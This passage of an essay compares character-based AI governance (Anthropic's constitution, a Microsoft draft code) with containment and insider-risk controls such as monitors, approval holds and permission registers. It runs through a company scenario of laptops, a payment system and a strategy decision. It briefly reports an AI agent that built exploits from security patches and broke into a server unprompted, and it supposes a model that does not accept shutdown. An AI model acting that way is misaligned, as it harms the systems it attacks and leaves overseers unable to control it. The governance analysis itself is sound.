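Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described the draft to Reuters as a constitution of sorts. The best-known document of that kind is Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic gives reasons for most of what it asks and generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It still includes some absolute prohibitions and asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight.

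The best argument for this approach is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. An honest adviser would mention, unasked, that its supplier's own product caused last year's worst incident, even if nobody had written a rule requiring it. The adviser's character matters most for decisions like the security strategy, because outside limits are least effective there.

Customers can't inspect an AI's character, and developers can misjudge it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Developers who rely on character therefore keep monitors and restricted permissions as a second defense.

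### Containment costs too much, or ordinary checks are enough

Some people object that containment gives up too much of what makes a model useful. The tests of FIDES support them, since its agents completed far fewer tasks than an ordinary agent without checks. A defender who needs approval for every response could also easily be too slow against an attack run by an AI agent. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) mentions a report by Google's threat researchers of an agent that read security patches, built working attacks from them and broke into a server, with no person directing it.

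This objection is strongest for laptops, where approvals would take twenty hours a night and prevent little harm. It is weaker for the payment system, because a short automatic hold still leaves the company most of the speed it needs. It hardly applies to the strategy, since the model needs no tools and the managers are in no hurry.

In a response to a talk Nadella gave in Sydney in November, Neely argues that companies should adopt AI the way a bank hires people. The bank establishes who someone is, limits what they may do and records everything. A brilliant analyst doesn't get the right to sign for the treasury account, because ability and permission are separate questions. Neely observes that most companies settle both questions with one click when they install an AI system, and keep no register of what they have delegated to it.

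Such a register would be cheap and would probably prevent many careless mistakes, but it would show only who may sign, not whose advice they follow. Neely is too generous in claiming that organizations solved insider risk for people generations ago, since Aldrich Ames spied inside the CIA for years.

### Where the positions conflict

Microsoft's code describes how a model should behave, and Nadella's essay deals with a model that doesn't behave that way, so the two address different problems and are compatible. Nadella explicitly sets the problem of alignment aside, so he isn't disagreeing with developers who work on it. The emergency brake does no harm if a model accepts shutdown willingly, and the company will need it if the model doesn't.

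There is a conflict over who makes the final decision about what a model does. Nadella wants each organization to determine independently what a model can access and do. Microsoft's draft and Anthropic's constitution both contain limits that neither users nor operators can override. Harmful actions are less likely when both the customer and the supplier can veto them. But the two conflict when the customer needs something the supplier forbids, as happened when the Department of War wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Outside controls can limit what a model is able to do, but they can't make it do what it was trained to refuse.

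People also disagree about how much authority a model should get for good character. Suppose the company's model has advised well for two years and its developer's tests show almost no misconduct. Someone who relies on character might let it shut down the payment system at three in the morning, since a tired analyst could well do worse. Nadella's approach would still require a person or a fixed limit, because neither the record nor the tests can rule out a fault that appears only on such a night. On the figures above, the company can avoid most of this dispute by accepting a thirty-minute hold.

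No similar compromise exists for the strategy. The managers can delay it, divide it into stages and ask for other opinions, but at some point they have to rely on somebody's judgment about risks they can't measure. Those who stress character want to make the adviser more honest, while those who stress institutions want to make the managers harder to mislead. The company can do both, but it can verify for itself only whether the managers have become harder to mislead.
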